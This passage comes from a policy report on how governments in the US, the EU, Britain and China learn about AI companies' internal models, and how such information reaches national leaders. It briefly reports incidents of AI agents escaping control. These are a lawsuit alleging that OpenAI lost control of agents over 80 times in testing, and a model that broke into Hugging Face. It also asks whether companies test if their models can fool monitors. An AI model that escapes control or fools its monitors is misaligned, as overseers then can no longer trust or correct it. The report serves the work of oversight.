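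The amendments also weakened the Act in ways that matter for internal models. The earlier version defined large developers by how much computing power they used, but the new one uses California's revenue threshold, so the hypothetical start-up with $5 billion and no customers would not count as large here either. The maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. And because the Act applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, it might not cover one that runs and is used entirely in San Francisco.

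New York's office has broad power to make rules and may require additional reports, so it could ask for information on capabilities without another statute. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have independent auditors check their compliance every year, a rule that neither California nor New York has, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

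### The European Union's early notice

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", or a danger of large-scale harm, if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Article 52 requires the company to notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets this condition or the company learns that it will.

Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so the notice could arrive before anyone has used the model. Heron, the imaginary model that needed 3 × 10^26 operations, would cross the European threshold after one thirtieth of its training. At that point, the Commission could know about an American model that the White House did not know about, because companies have had no comparable federal duty in the United States since Trump revoked Biden's order.

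The notice must show that the model meets the condition for systemic risk. It doesn't have to include how well the model can break codes or run experiments, and a company can't know most of that before training is finished.

#### Does the Act cover a model that only employees use?

The AI Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models "on the market" in the EU. A model that only employees use is not on the market in the ordinary sense, so a company might conclude that it does not have to notify the Commission. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model supports this view because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

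Kwon and Casper argue that the Act still covers most internal models in daily use. The Act distinguishes a model from the larger AI system that contains it, and a developer can put a system "into service" by supplying it for its own use. Engineers usually work with a model through tools connected to the company's code and computers, so they are using a system. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a company that builds its own model into a system and puts the system into service should be treated as having placed the model on the market.

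But a company could also cite Recital 97 in its defence, because the recital exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A regulator could reply that, according to the next sentence, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, which seems to favour covering frontier models. Still, recitals only help to interpret the binding articles, and Kwon and Casper acknowledge that key boundaries remain untested.

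A related dispute concerns the exemption for systems and models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper think this protects, for example, a model built to study how AI misbehaves, but not one that speeds up work on the next commercial product. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach would be a hard case. OpenAI never meant to release it, so the company could call its purpose scientific. A regulator could answer that OpenAI does research to build products.

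The Commission would also have a stronger case if staff in Dublin or Paris used the model than if only engineers in California did, because the Act covers systems that companies put into service in the EU.

#### What the Commission would receive

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains how companies can comply with the Act. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined. Signatories promise to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and to report serious incidents even if the model never reaches the market. Such incidents include serious cybersecurity breaches, so the Code could cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which California's law did not cover.

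The Code also requires a company to submit a detailed Model Report, which describes a model's capabilities and evaluation results, but only when the company places the model on the market. A leader's analysts would find this report far more useful than a risk summary. For a purely internal model, according to Kwon and Casper, the Commission mainly receives the company's Safety and Security Framework, a high-level description of its procedures.

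This is hard to reconcile with the argument about Recital 97. If using a model internally counts as placing it on the market, the company should also have to submit the detailed report. A company could therefore accept that it must notify the Commission but still dispute how much it must disclose.

For most frontier models, even a complete report would go to the European Commission and not to the developer's home government. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American, and the Act does not oblige the Commission to brief Washington. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting confidential business information, so an American official could in principle learn of an American model from that list. The French developer Mistral is based in the EU, but the French president would still depend on the Commission or the company for the details.

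### Britain's voluntary access

British law does not require companies to report their internal models. Since 2023, leading developers have voluntarily let the AI Security Institute (AISI) test models before release. AISI's staff can look for abilities that the developer missed, so they may learn much more about a model than anyone reading a quarterly summary in California. But they can test only the models that companies offer them.

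Another government could interfere with this access, as became clear in September 2026. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the American government had tested them. Politico broke the story on 24 September, two days after Trump and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, met at the United Nations. A British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day.

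The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House. A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The concern is reasonable if a model can find flaws in software that both countries use, but Britain has the same reason to want early access. The official also gave a simpler reason, "Because they're American companies", and said the policy applied to every new frontier model.

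Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI, whose director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access. The company said it was working with the American government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. If American testers took the full 30 days that the June order allows, and AISI had to wait for them, the British prime minister's information would be a month older than it needed to be. Washington might also go without AISI's help in finding problems that American testers had missed.

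The reported request named only OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google DeepMind, which is based in London and owned by an American company. Google could still keep a DeepMind model from AISI, because the institute has no legal right to see it.

### China's filing rules and other channels

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file information about their algorithms with the authorities. The Measures expressly exclude companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. Alibaba and DeepSeek therefore do not have to file information under these rules about a model that only their own staff use.

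In China, a company has to deal with regulators before a public launch, so officials may see a new product before its users do. But the technical standard that a Chinese standards committee issued in 2024 for assessing such products concentrates on forbidden political content, discrimination and violations of people's rights. An official could learn from such an assessment whether a chatbot gives acceptable answers about Chinese history, but not whether it can break into a foreign network.

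Another set of Chinese rules, on ethics reviews in science and technology, has applied to research itself since December 2023. The rules require outside experts to re-examine certain projects, including algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems for uses with safety or health risks. A general-purpose internal model might fall into one of these categories, but it is not clear that a company would have to treat it that way.

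The Chinese government can also learn about companies by means other than AI rules. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with the state's intelligence work, and the Communist Party has branches inside many private companies. In 2021 a state-backed investor took a 1% stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and a seat on its board. Some executives also meet the country's leaders. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on the day the company released R1, and another with Xi Jinping the following month.

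These powers and contacts make it easier for Chinese officials than for American ones to ask questions. But officials may not ask the right questions, and Xi may not hear the answers. A Party secretary or a board member may know little about AI, and executives who want state support may exaggerate, just as American ones may. Outsiders do not know whether Chinese companies regularly give the government test results for unreleased models. A foreign analyst who assumes that Beijing knows everything its companies know may be making the mistake Jervis described, of seeing a rival as more centralised than it is.

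### The gaps these regimes share

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in American and European rules on companies' internal use of AI models. It is often unclear whether a rule applies, companies show compliance at particular moments even though their models keep changing, and officials depend on what companies tell them. The study does not cover Britain or China, where the same problems arise in different forms.

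Scope is least certain in the EU, where the law may or may not cover a model used only inside the company. California and New York clearly cover internal use, but both require a company's framework to cover how it reviews risks before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, without defining that word. For example, a dozen researchers might use a model day and night to run thousands of experiments, which is limited use if measured by staff but enormous if measured by the work the model does. The published Chinese filing rules are clearer, because they exclude models used only internally.

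Any reporting schedule can miss changes to a model. A quarterly summary can describe an assessment that is already three months old. Under the European Code, a company is instead supposed to provide a new Model Report when a model's capabilities change materially, for example because it gains new tools or more computing power to run on. That suits internal models much better, but the company decides what is material, and it may not have to provide a Model Report for an internal model at all. AISI and the Chinese regulators may examine a version close to release, after the company has used the model internally for months.

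The hardest gap to close is officials' dependence on companies for information. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as an approach in which companies manage and disclose risks while government bodies check their claims. Kwon and Casper find that neither California's law nor New York's provides an independent way to verify companies' summaries. The text of SB 53 supports them. The attorney general can sue a company for a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, but the law does not let the Office of Emergency Services inspect the model to check whether a statement is true.

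California's dispute with OpenAI suggests that even a legal demand may not get a company to disclose everything it knows. In November 2026 the state sued OpenAI under its unfair business practices law. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas largely with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If these allegations are true, officials knew which company to ask and had the power to ask it, but still did not get a full answer.

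| Jurisdiction | What a company must report about internal use | To whom | How often | Could it reach the leader of the company's home country? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments; critical safety incidents | State Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets; incidents within 15 days | Incident reports can go to Washington; the law gives no express route for the summaries |
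| New York, from January 2027 | The same | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Every three months, unless the office agrees to another schedule; incidents within 72 hours | Yes, if the office chooses to forward them |
| European Union | Notice of a model with systemic risk, if the Act covers internal use; serious incidents under the Code | European Commission | Notice within two weeks; later reports depend on events | No required route to Washington; French leaders would depend on the Commission or Mistral |
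| Britain | Nothing; companies may offer AISI access | AISI, if the company agrees | No fixed schedule | For American companies, only if Britain shares its findings |
| China | Nothing under the public filing rules; duties under the ethics rules are unclear | Regulators, once a company prepares a public service | Before a public launch | Possible through the Party, intelligence agencies or personal contact; how much Xi learns is unknown |

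## Who in government may be told, and does it reach the leader?

Under reporting laws and testing agreements, information about an internal model goes to one office, and it usually has to pass through several more people to reach the head of government. An American president may lawfully receive all of it, because presidents don't need a security clearance to see secrets. The people in between need a clearance to read classified reports, and even those who have one may see no reason to pass a report on.

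### From a researcher to the president

Suppose that on 10 April a researcher notices that Heron, the imaginary model that 300 engineers use, can take over a controller common in water-treatment plants. Suppose also that the developer is willing to tell the government. The finding might pass through five people or offices on its way to the president.

| Who has the finding | What could stop it | What could distort it |
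|---|---|---|
| The researcher | Managers doubt the result, or nobody connects it with earlier warnings | Excitement about a new model |
| The company's managers, lawyers and Washington staff | Fear of a lawsuit, a leak or restrictions on a launch | A wish to win a contract or avoid regulation |
| Government testers | Too few staff to check the result, or no access to the model | Testing a version with more safeguards than the one the researcher used |
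| Intelligence analysts | No permission to read the testers' report, or a job that covers only foreign countries | Cutting a page of conditions to one sentence |
| The president's advisers | More urgent news that day, or a dispute over which agency is in charge | An adviser's own opinion of the company |

The testers might write that Heron took over the controller in 3 of 20 attempts after they gave it a map of the network, but the president might hear that AI can now poison the water supply.

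If each of the five passes on the finding 80% of the time, it reaches the president in about 33% of cases (0.8⁵). With only two people in the chain, the figure is 64%. With a second, separate chain of five, the chance that at least one report gets through rises to about 55%. These calculations treat each decision as independent, which is unrealistic because an alarming finding gets more attention at every stage than a dull one. A gradual change, such as a model taking over its developer's research, would probably get lost more often than a single dramatic break-in.

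Shortening the chain speeds up reports, but it also removes people who might notice that a company's claim is false.

### Clearances and need-to-know

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, contains the main rules on classified information. To read classified information, a person needs a security clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a "need-to-know", which means an official has decided that the person needs that particular information for a government task. An analyst with a Top Secret clearance who works on Russian submarines therefore has no right to read a report on Heron. Some Top Secret material also sits in compartments that require separate permission.

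People can apply for a clearance only if a government agency or an already cleared company sponsors them. Investigators then check things such as their debts, criminal record and foreign contacts. The process often takes months, and Heron was internal to its company for only five months. The government also generally grants clearances only to American citizens. Many AI researchers in the United States come from abroad, so the person who knows a model best may not be allowed to attend a classified discussion of it.

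The company needs its own approval, called a facility clearance, before it can do classified work. An agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor the company. The government checks whether foreigners own or influence it, and certain senior managers need personal clearances. To keep classified documents on its premises, the company also needs approved storage.

Frontier companies do not publish how many of their employees have security clearances. Some employees probably have them, because in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). But the employees who install a product on a military network may know nothing about a research model that a few colleagues are testing.

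This shortage matters more because the threshold for covered frontier models is classified. Heron's developer knows what the model can do, and the NSA knows which abilities it considers dangerous. If nobody at the company has the right clearance, the NSA cannot fully explain what it is looking for, and the company may not realise that a result in its files is important.

### Why a company's own discovery is not automatically secret

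Under Executive Order 13526, an authorised official can classify information only if the government owns it, produced it, had it produced or controls it. The information must also fall into a listed category, such as science and technology related to national security, and the official must judge that its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. A company's findings about its own model, made on its own computers and with its own money, normally fail the first condition.

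If CAISI tests Heron, officials can classify the resulting report because the government produced it, but the classification does not cover the developer's own knowledge of the model. A tester might then be forbidden to discuss Heron with an uncleared colleague, while 300 engineers at the developer discuss it with each other.

Nuclear weapons are the main exception. If Heron worked out something new about bomb design, the result might be Restricted Data as soon as it appeared on the screen, and the researcher reading it might not be authorized to see it. The government can also order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret, but a company that wants to hide a model's abilities has no reason to describe them in a patent application.

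For most other discoveries, the government has to persuade the companies. The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026 seem to have been handled this way. Anthropic and OpenAI consulted officials about what to disclose, and the joint statement describes the decision to withhold their methods as the companies' own.

Other laws protect a company's secrets once an agency has them. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a trade secret without legal authority can go to prison for up to a year and must be fired. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records, exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 also protects some information about cyber threats.

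None of these laws stops an agency from briefing the president. But they may delay or weaken a report, because an official unsure what a company's testing agreement allows has good reason to ask a lawyer first or to leave out the details that would make the report useful.

### Why intelligence agencies cannot simply find out

The United States has some of the most capable spies in the world, but its government relies on companies such as OpenAI to tell it about their unreleased models, largely because the law limits domestic spying. Many of those limits date from the years after a mid-1970s Senate inquiry, led by Frank Church, showed that the CIA, the NSA and the FBI had spied on Americans at home.

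Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, defines foreign intelligence as information about the capabilities, intentions and activities of foreign governments, organisations and people, and of international terrorists. Information about an American company's new model falls outside that definition. The order counts a company incorporated in the United States as a "United States person", unless a foreign government directs and controls it. Agencies may collect information about such persons only under procedures approved by the attorney general. Agencies other than the FBI may not gather foreign intelligence inside the country to learn about Americans' domestic activities. An agency may secretly place someone in an American organisation only in limited circumstances.

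Statutes add to these limits. The National Security Act of 1947 denies the CIA any internal security functions. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, the government generally needs a court order to tap communications inside the country for intelligence purposes. To get one, it must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and training a very good model does not make a company a foreign agent. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, allowed surveillance without individual court orders, but only of foreigners abroad.

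These rules do not protect DeepSeek. American law lets the agencies pursue a foreign company's secrets much more freely than a domestic one's, and they may break into a Chinese laboratory's network or recruit one of its engineers. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump issued in June, also treats foreign and American companies differently. It instructs the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI. It tells agencies to form partnerships with "willing" American companies, mainly to help them protect their technology, for example by vetting staff and sharing warnings about threats.

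An analyst might therefore have access to stolen test results for a Chinese internal model but only press releases for its American counterpart. Comparing the two would make the United States look weaker than it is.

Some government staff may have less first-hand experience of current AI than members of the public who use it. In the same memorandum, Trump tells the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to buy the most advanced models faster, so that their staff no longer have weaker AI than the public does.

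The agencies have some lawful ways to learn about domestic models. Executive Order 12333 allows them to collect information with a company's consent. The FBI can also investigate crimes and foreign espionage, and a court can authorize it to search a company's records, but it needs grounds for suspicion. It may have them if a model breaks into another company, as OpenAI's did, but not if a model only designs better experiments.

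The NSA could also learn about a domestic model by intercepting foreign communications. Suppose a foreign spy steals Heron's test results and the NSA intercepts the spy's message home. That message is foreign intelligence, so analysts may report it. They would normally replace the developer's name with a phrase such as "a US company", unless readers needed the name to understand the report. A presidential adviser might therefore read that an American model has alarmed a rival government without learning which company made it.

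These limits still apply to Jay Clayton, who is both chair of the SI Force and Director of National Intelligence. As chair, he can ask a chief executive what the company has built, but being Director does not let him order the NSA to tap the company's phones to find out.

### CAISI's size and influence

Since spying is mostly ruled out, the government depends on testers the companies admit voluntarily. CAISI has more experience with this testing than any other civilian office in Washington. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were never released to the public, according to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*. Developers frequently gave it versions without the usual safeguards. For those models, a few officials probably had a good idea of what the company had built.

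CAISI is very small for this work. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, calls it "tiny" and puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of Britain's AISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July, includes half of a two-year loan and puts the total at $15 million. It says AISI receives almost six times as much and employs more than three times as many people. CAISI probably has far fewer staff than The Next Web's figure of "fewer than 200" suggests, since $15 million divided among 200 people would be $75,000 each, with nothing left for computing.

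CAISI also has no statute setting out its role, and it cannot issue subpoenas, compel a company to disclose anything or block a release. When Transformer's article appeared, a bill in the House of Representatives would have put CAISI's existing work into law and raised its funding to $20 million, still a small fraction of AISI's.

CAISI's leadership has changed repeatedly. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July and that the director of NIST also became CAISI's acting head. CAISI still had no permanent director in November. Company staff may hesitate to call an office when they don't know who will run it next month.

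CAISI's findings can also fail to influence the people who decide. The administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June. CAISI seems to have tested the model involved only days before it went offline, but Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle among people with access to the president, including his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Politico's list of seven officials who took part in the first discussions, which Transformer repeats, does not include Fall, though he held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday.

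Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Bessent was the point of contact when Amazon raised concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models. He does not directly oversee AI testing. A rich company that can call a cabinet secretary can get a concern to the president faster than a government tester can. Amazon may well have been right to worry, but the president's advisers had no particular reason to hear from CAISI before acting on such a call.

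The administration has since been moving the testers closer to the president. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior CAISI officials would answer to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Moving the testers removes a step between them and the president, so their reports would reach him sooner, and it could bring them more attention and money. Critics worry that political appointees could make the reports less accurate by softening findings that embarrass the industry.

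In Britain, AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI, according to Transformer. When AISI does get access to a model, a finding may therefore need to pass through only one person to reach the prime minister. According to the same article, OpenAI and Anthropic credit AISI in their safety documents with discovering several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. That could mean that AISI tests better, but CAISI may also have reported its discoveries in secret.

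### What other officials, Congress and the public can see

In June 2026 the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarising the Wall Street Journal, names Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction. It also cites growing concern that criminals could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

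The halt was not complete. Representative Ro Khanna (2026) cites an assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 that CAISI and AISI carried out in July and that appeared on NIST's website. He complained that CAISI no longer reported on Chinese models' propaganda and censorship. In June, the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) had asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", arguing that open findings help other researchers.

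Published assessments reach officials who have no clearance or whom nobody thought to include, and a presidential adviser can read one without waiting for an agency to send it. When CAISI stops publishing, these people depend entirely on others in government to pass the findings on. Secrecy is still easy to defend for a detailed account of how a model breaks into a bank's systems.

Members of Congress do not need clearances either, but their staff do, and the executive branch largely decides which of its secrets to show members. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) says the June order gives the federal government an "early look" at powerful models, but only a few agencies get that look. In September the advocacy group ARI (2026) and other organisations wrote to the Senate that neither lawmakers nor the public had "any meaningful insight into what these models can do". This claim comes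 from campaigners, and some members may have received private briefings.

*Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that in October the Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal directly pressed the administration about the industry's influence on the August framework. They also asked for basic facts about the government's testing system, which was already more than two months old: which abilities and risks it tests for, which benchmarks it uses and what happens when a model fails. They set a deadline of 19 October, according to 李's Chinese news report on the letter, *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策*.

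The companies knew more about the framework than the senators did. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller firms attended a meeting in Washington on 4 August to review it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) noted that policymakers and American allies outside the process would have to guess at its contents.

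Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four government bodies on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government first released 132 pages, but the AI critic Gary Marcus said these revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

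On 30 October the government withheld everything else it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists the 30 records, totalling 60 pages. One is the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July, and another is a draft executive order. The other 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model. The government argued that the partners' names came from the companies' confidential customer lists.

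The government cited national security, among other grounds, for withholding the framework. That exemption applies only to properly classified information, yet company representatives had already reviewed the framework in August. Perhaps they all held clearances, or saw an unclassified version. The government may also have classified the document afterwards, which Executive Order 13526 permits under strict conditions. If the framework is classified, an official in another department needs a clearance and a need-to-know to read its rules on when a company should offer a model for review.

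### Harry Truman and the atomic bomb

In 1945 the American government did not need a company to tell it about its most important secret, the atomic bomb, yet Harry Truman still did not know about the bomb shortly before he became president. He had come close to finding out two years earlier. As a senator he led a committee that investigated waste in war production, and in June 1943 it began asking about a huge plutonium plant being built near Pasco, Washington. When Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, telephoned Truman and said that the plant was part of a very important secret development, Truman agreed at once not to pursue the matter.

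A month later, though, Truman wrote to a friend that the plant would produce "a terrific explosion" for a secret weapon. He therefore knew a little about the project before he became president, although the usual account is that he knew nothing. When he asked about the plant again in 1944, Stimson refused to tell him more and wrote in his diary that Truman was a nuisance.

Others in Congress learned much more. In February 1944 Stimson, General George Marshall and Vannevar Bush briefed three leaders of the House of Representatives, because they needed Congress to approve the money without a debate. When Truman became vice-president in January 1945, he did not know about the bomb, although the Speaker of the House did. No law stopped Roosevelt from telling Truman, but he seems never to have done so in the 82 days they served together.

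Roosevelt died on 12 April. That evening, after Truman's first cabinet meeting, Stimson stayed behind to tell him about a new explosive of almost unbelievable power, without explaining further. James Byrnes, a former senior adviser to Roosevelt, told him more the next day. Truman learned the details on 25 April, when Stimson brought a short memorandum and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, brought a longer report. Groves entered the White House by a back way so that reporters would not connect the two visits. Stimson wrote in his memorandum that within four months the United States would probably have a bomb that could destroy a whole city.

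The delay did little harm, partly because Groves's team did not test a bomb until 16 July. Truman had almost twelve weeks to think before the test, and he approved a committee to advise him on the bomb's use. On 24 July, at the Potsdam conference, he told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Stalin showed little surprise, since his spies had been reporting on the project for years.

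The officials who kept the atomic bomb secret from Vice President Truman followed the need-to-know rule, but the rule failed because he could become president at any moment. Briefing only the president on AI has the same weakness, because the government loses the information when the president leaves office unless an informed adviser stays on or there is a written record.

The comparison with AI is also flawed in other ways. President Roosevelt knew about the bomb because he had approved the project. The officials who briefed Truman also ran the project, so they could answer his questions, and they had nothing to sell him. An adviser who briefs a president on Heron might have to rely on a company's description of a model that no official has used.

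Truman's briefing also stayed useful for months, because the bomb Stimson described in April was essentially the one that exploded in July. If a model's ability doubles every three months, a briefing on it would understate that ability by a factor of almost two after the same interval.

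## What would a useful confidential briefing contain?

A confidential briefing is a non-public account of internal models that a company gives to named officials. Developers keep changing their models, so a single briefing would soon go out of date. Whoever designs the briefings has to decide what prompts one, what it contains, who receives it, how often the company updates it, how the government checks it and how to protect the secrets in it. Each choice can lengthen or shorten the information lag.

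### What should prompt a briefing?

Suppose the developer of Heron, the imaginary model, finishes training it on 15 March, and 300 engineers start using it on 1 April. On 29 April the developer's tests show that Heron has passed an agreed threshold for cyberattacks. The developer would have a week to report each of these events, or it could report at the end of each quarter.

| What prompts the report | When officials first hear | Information lag |
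|---|---|---|
| End of training | 22 March | None for Heron's existence; probably weeks for most of its abilities |
| First internal use | 8 April | One week for what the developer already knows |
| Passing a capability threshold | 6 May | Five weeks |
| Fixed quarterly date | 30 June | Three months |

A report at the end of training gives officials time to arrange tests, but the developer knows little about the model at that point. A threshold keeps the number of reports small, but the timing depends on when the developer runs the test, and officials never hear about a model that stays just below it. A fixed date is the easiest to enforce, because officials know when to expect a report and can call if it does not arrive. Heron is the worst case for a quarterly report, since its engineers started work the day after a quarter ended. The average wait would be about six weeks.

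First internal use is the best trigger for reducing the lag, but Kwon and Casper point out that there may be no single moment when it begins. Charnock and colleagues avoid this problem by counting a model as internally deployed if it does "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data, testing other models or maintaining the company's core infrastructure. A company could record the first time it gives a model such a task, however many users the model has. The definition also includes models that customers can use, which makes sense because the company's own copy may have fewer restrictions.

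Briefings triggered only by new models would miss improvements to old ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) recommends selecting developers for review rather than individual models, because a system's abilities also depend on its computing power and the software around it. Giving Heron better tools in June, for example, might improve it as much as retraining would.

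The best arrangement is probably for the company to send a short notice within a week of the first privileged task, another after any material change, and a monthly report in case it misjudges what is material. If an ability doubles every three months, a leader who relies on month-old information underestimates it by a factor of about 1.3, and one who relies on year-old information underestimates it by a factor of 16.

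### What should a company disclose?

Maheshwari and colleagues have written a guide to writing risk reports that would satisfy the California and New York laws and the European Code of Practice at once. A developer would write a report whenever it began using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would have to argue in it that the model was safe to use. To keep the work manageable, the report could generally focus on the most capable or most dangerous internal model. Evidence about threats from company insiders would mainly go to regulators in confidence.

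This would produce timely reports, but like California's summaries, they would cover what a safety regulator needs to know and might include little about how much stronger a model is than public ones.

Charnock and colleagues come closer to what a leader needs. They list questions for developers in four categories:

- **Capabilities:** How is the internal model related to public ones, and where has it moved well ahead of them, for example in cyberattacks? How does it score on tests of AI research and programming? What share of the computing power that the company spends on running models internally goes to internal models?
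- **Usage:** What tasks does the model do? Does it work unsupervised for seconds, minutes, hours or days? What proportion of changes to the company's training process does a human expert review?
- **Safety measures:** How does the company monitor the model, and has it tried to get the model to fool its monitors?
- **Governance:** Which uses does the company forbid? Roughly how many employees have access, and how senior are they?

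The most important question for a leader is where a model has moved ahead of public ones. The question about unsupervised work also matters if the leader has promised a rival that humans will supervise AI research. Some other questions, such as how a company trains its staff to report incidents, can stay with the regulator.

Under this proposal, developers would report test scores after every major update or every 90 days, whichever came first. Charnock and colleagues admit that the best models may score close to the maximum on the two tests they suggest, RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro. A leader who saw scores rise from 96% to 97% might conclude that progress had almost stopped, when the test had become too easy. Officials would have to keep replacing the tests and run each new one on older models to keep the results comparable.

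#### Measuring how much research AI does

In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that major developers disclose whether and how much they use their own AI to develop new models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that the proposal came while Jay Clayton's task force was shaping the government's relationship with developers.

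Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) had described a duty of this kind in detail two months earlier. The proposal borrows from the rules for companies listed on American stock exchanges, which must publish quarterly accounts and announce important events quickly. An AI developer would file a confidential report every quarter on how far it had automated its research, and another within four business days of discovering a material change.

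The reports would rely on figures that an outsider can audit, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work and the share of that work's results that a human examines. Developers could add their own estimates, such as the hours of researchers' work the AI had replaced, but only as a supplement. This priority is sensible because an official could check a record of computing use much more easily than an estimate of productivity, such as Anthropic's report that Mythos Preview had made its staff about four times as productive on average, according to Charnock and colleagues.

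The developer would also have to report whether human oversight was meaningful. For that, people would need, among other things, enough time to assess the AI's work and the ability to intervene before it went into wider use. A company whose AI made 10,000 changes a day, all approved by a single supervisor, would not meet this standard.

The blueprint covers developers that train a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It has no revenue threshold, so it would include a start-up with investors but no customers, which California's law exempts.

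The main weakness of these filings for a leader is that they cover only automated research. Each developer would also publish a safety framework stating when it would notify federal authorities about other dangers, and government examiners would test its models. A leader would therefore learn of a leap in cyber capabilities separately from the quarterly report, and perhaps at a different time.

### Who should receive it?

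Two proposals address national-security officials more directly. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* recommends that developers report the results of tests for dangerous capabilities to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau would sort the reports by urgency and distribute them, and groups of agencies and companies would prepare a response. For example, if a model could break into water-treatment plants, the people who protect those plants would hear about it.

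In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (2026), Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend giving CAISI a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet-level official. They also recommend raising its budget to at least $84 million a year and its staff to 184, though they consider its autonomy more important than its size. CAISI would stay in the Commerce Department but advise the whole government.

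They also want companies to share the differences between their internal and public models on every measure, which is the comparison a leader needs. But they recommend sharing this voluntarily and mostly in public, and advise against legally requiring it. A company with an unusually large lead would have the strongest reason not to volunteer this information.

Under either proposal, somebody would still have to condense the reports into a few sentences about what had changed before a president could use them to decide whether to threaten or reassure a rival. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, warns that the government lacks usable arrangements for clearances and for sharing data between agencies, and that distributing information may be harder than collecting it.

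The route a report takes through government matters as much as who receives it. Suppose the company takes a week to write its report, government testers take three weeks to check it, and three offices in turn each keep it for a week. The leader hears about the model after seven weeks. If the report goes to the president's national security adviser as soon as the government receives it, the leader can hear within two weeks and receive the test results later.

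An early report is also risky, because the company may be wrong and a leader may act on its claim even while doubting it. A notice sent before anyone in the government has confirmed the claim should therefore state that plainly. It should also state that the model exists, what the company claims about it and when the test results will arrive.

The vice president and at least one senior career official should receive the same briefing, with a written record, so that the information survives a sudden change of president.

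### What could companies get in return?

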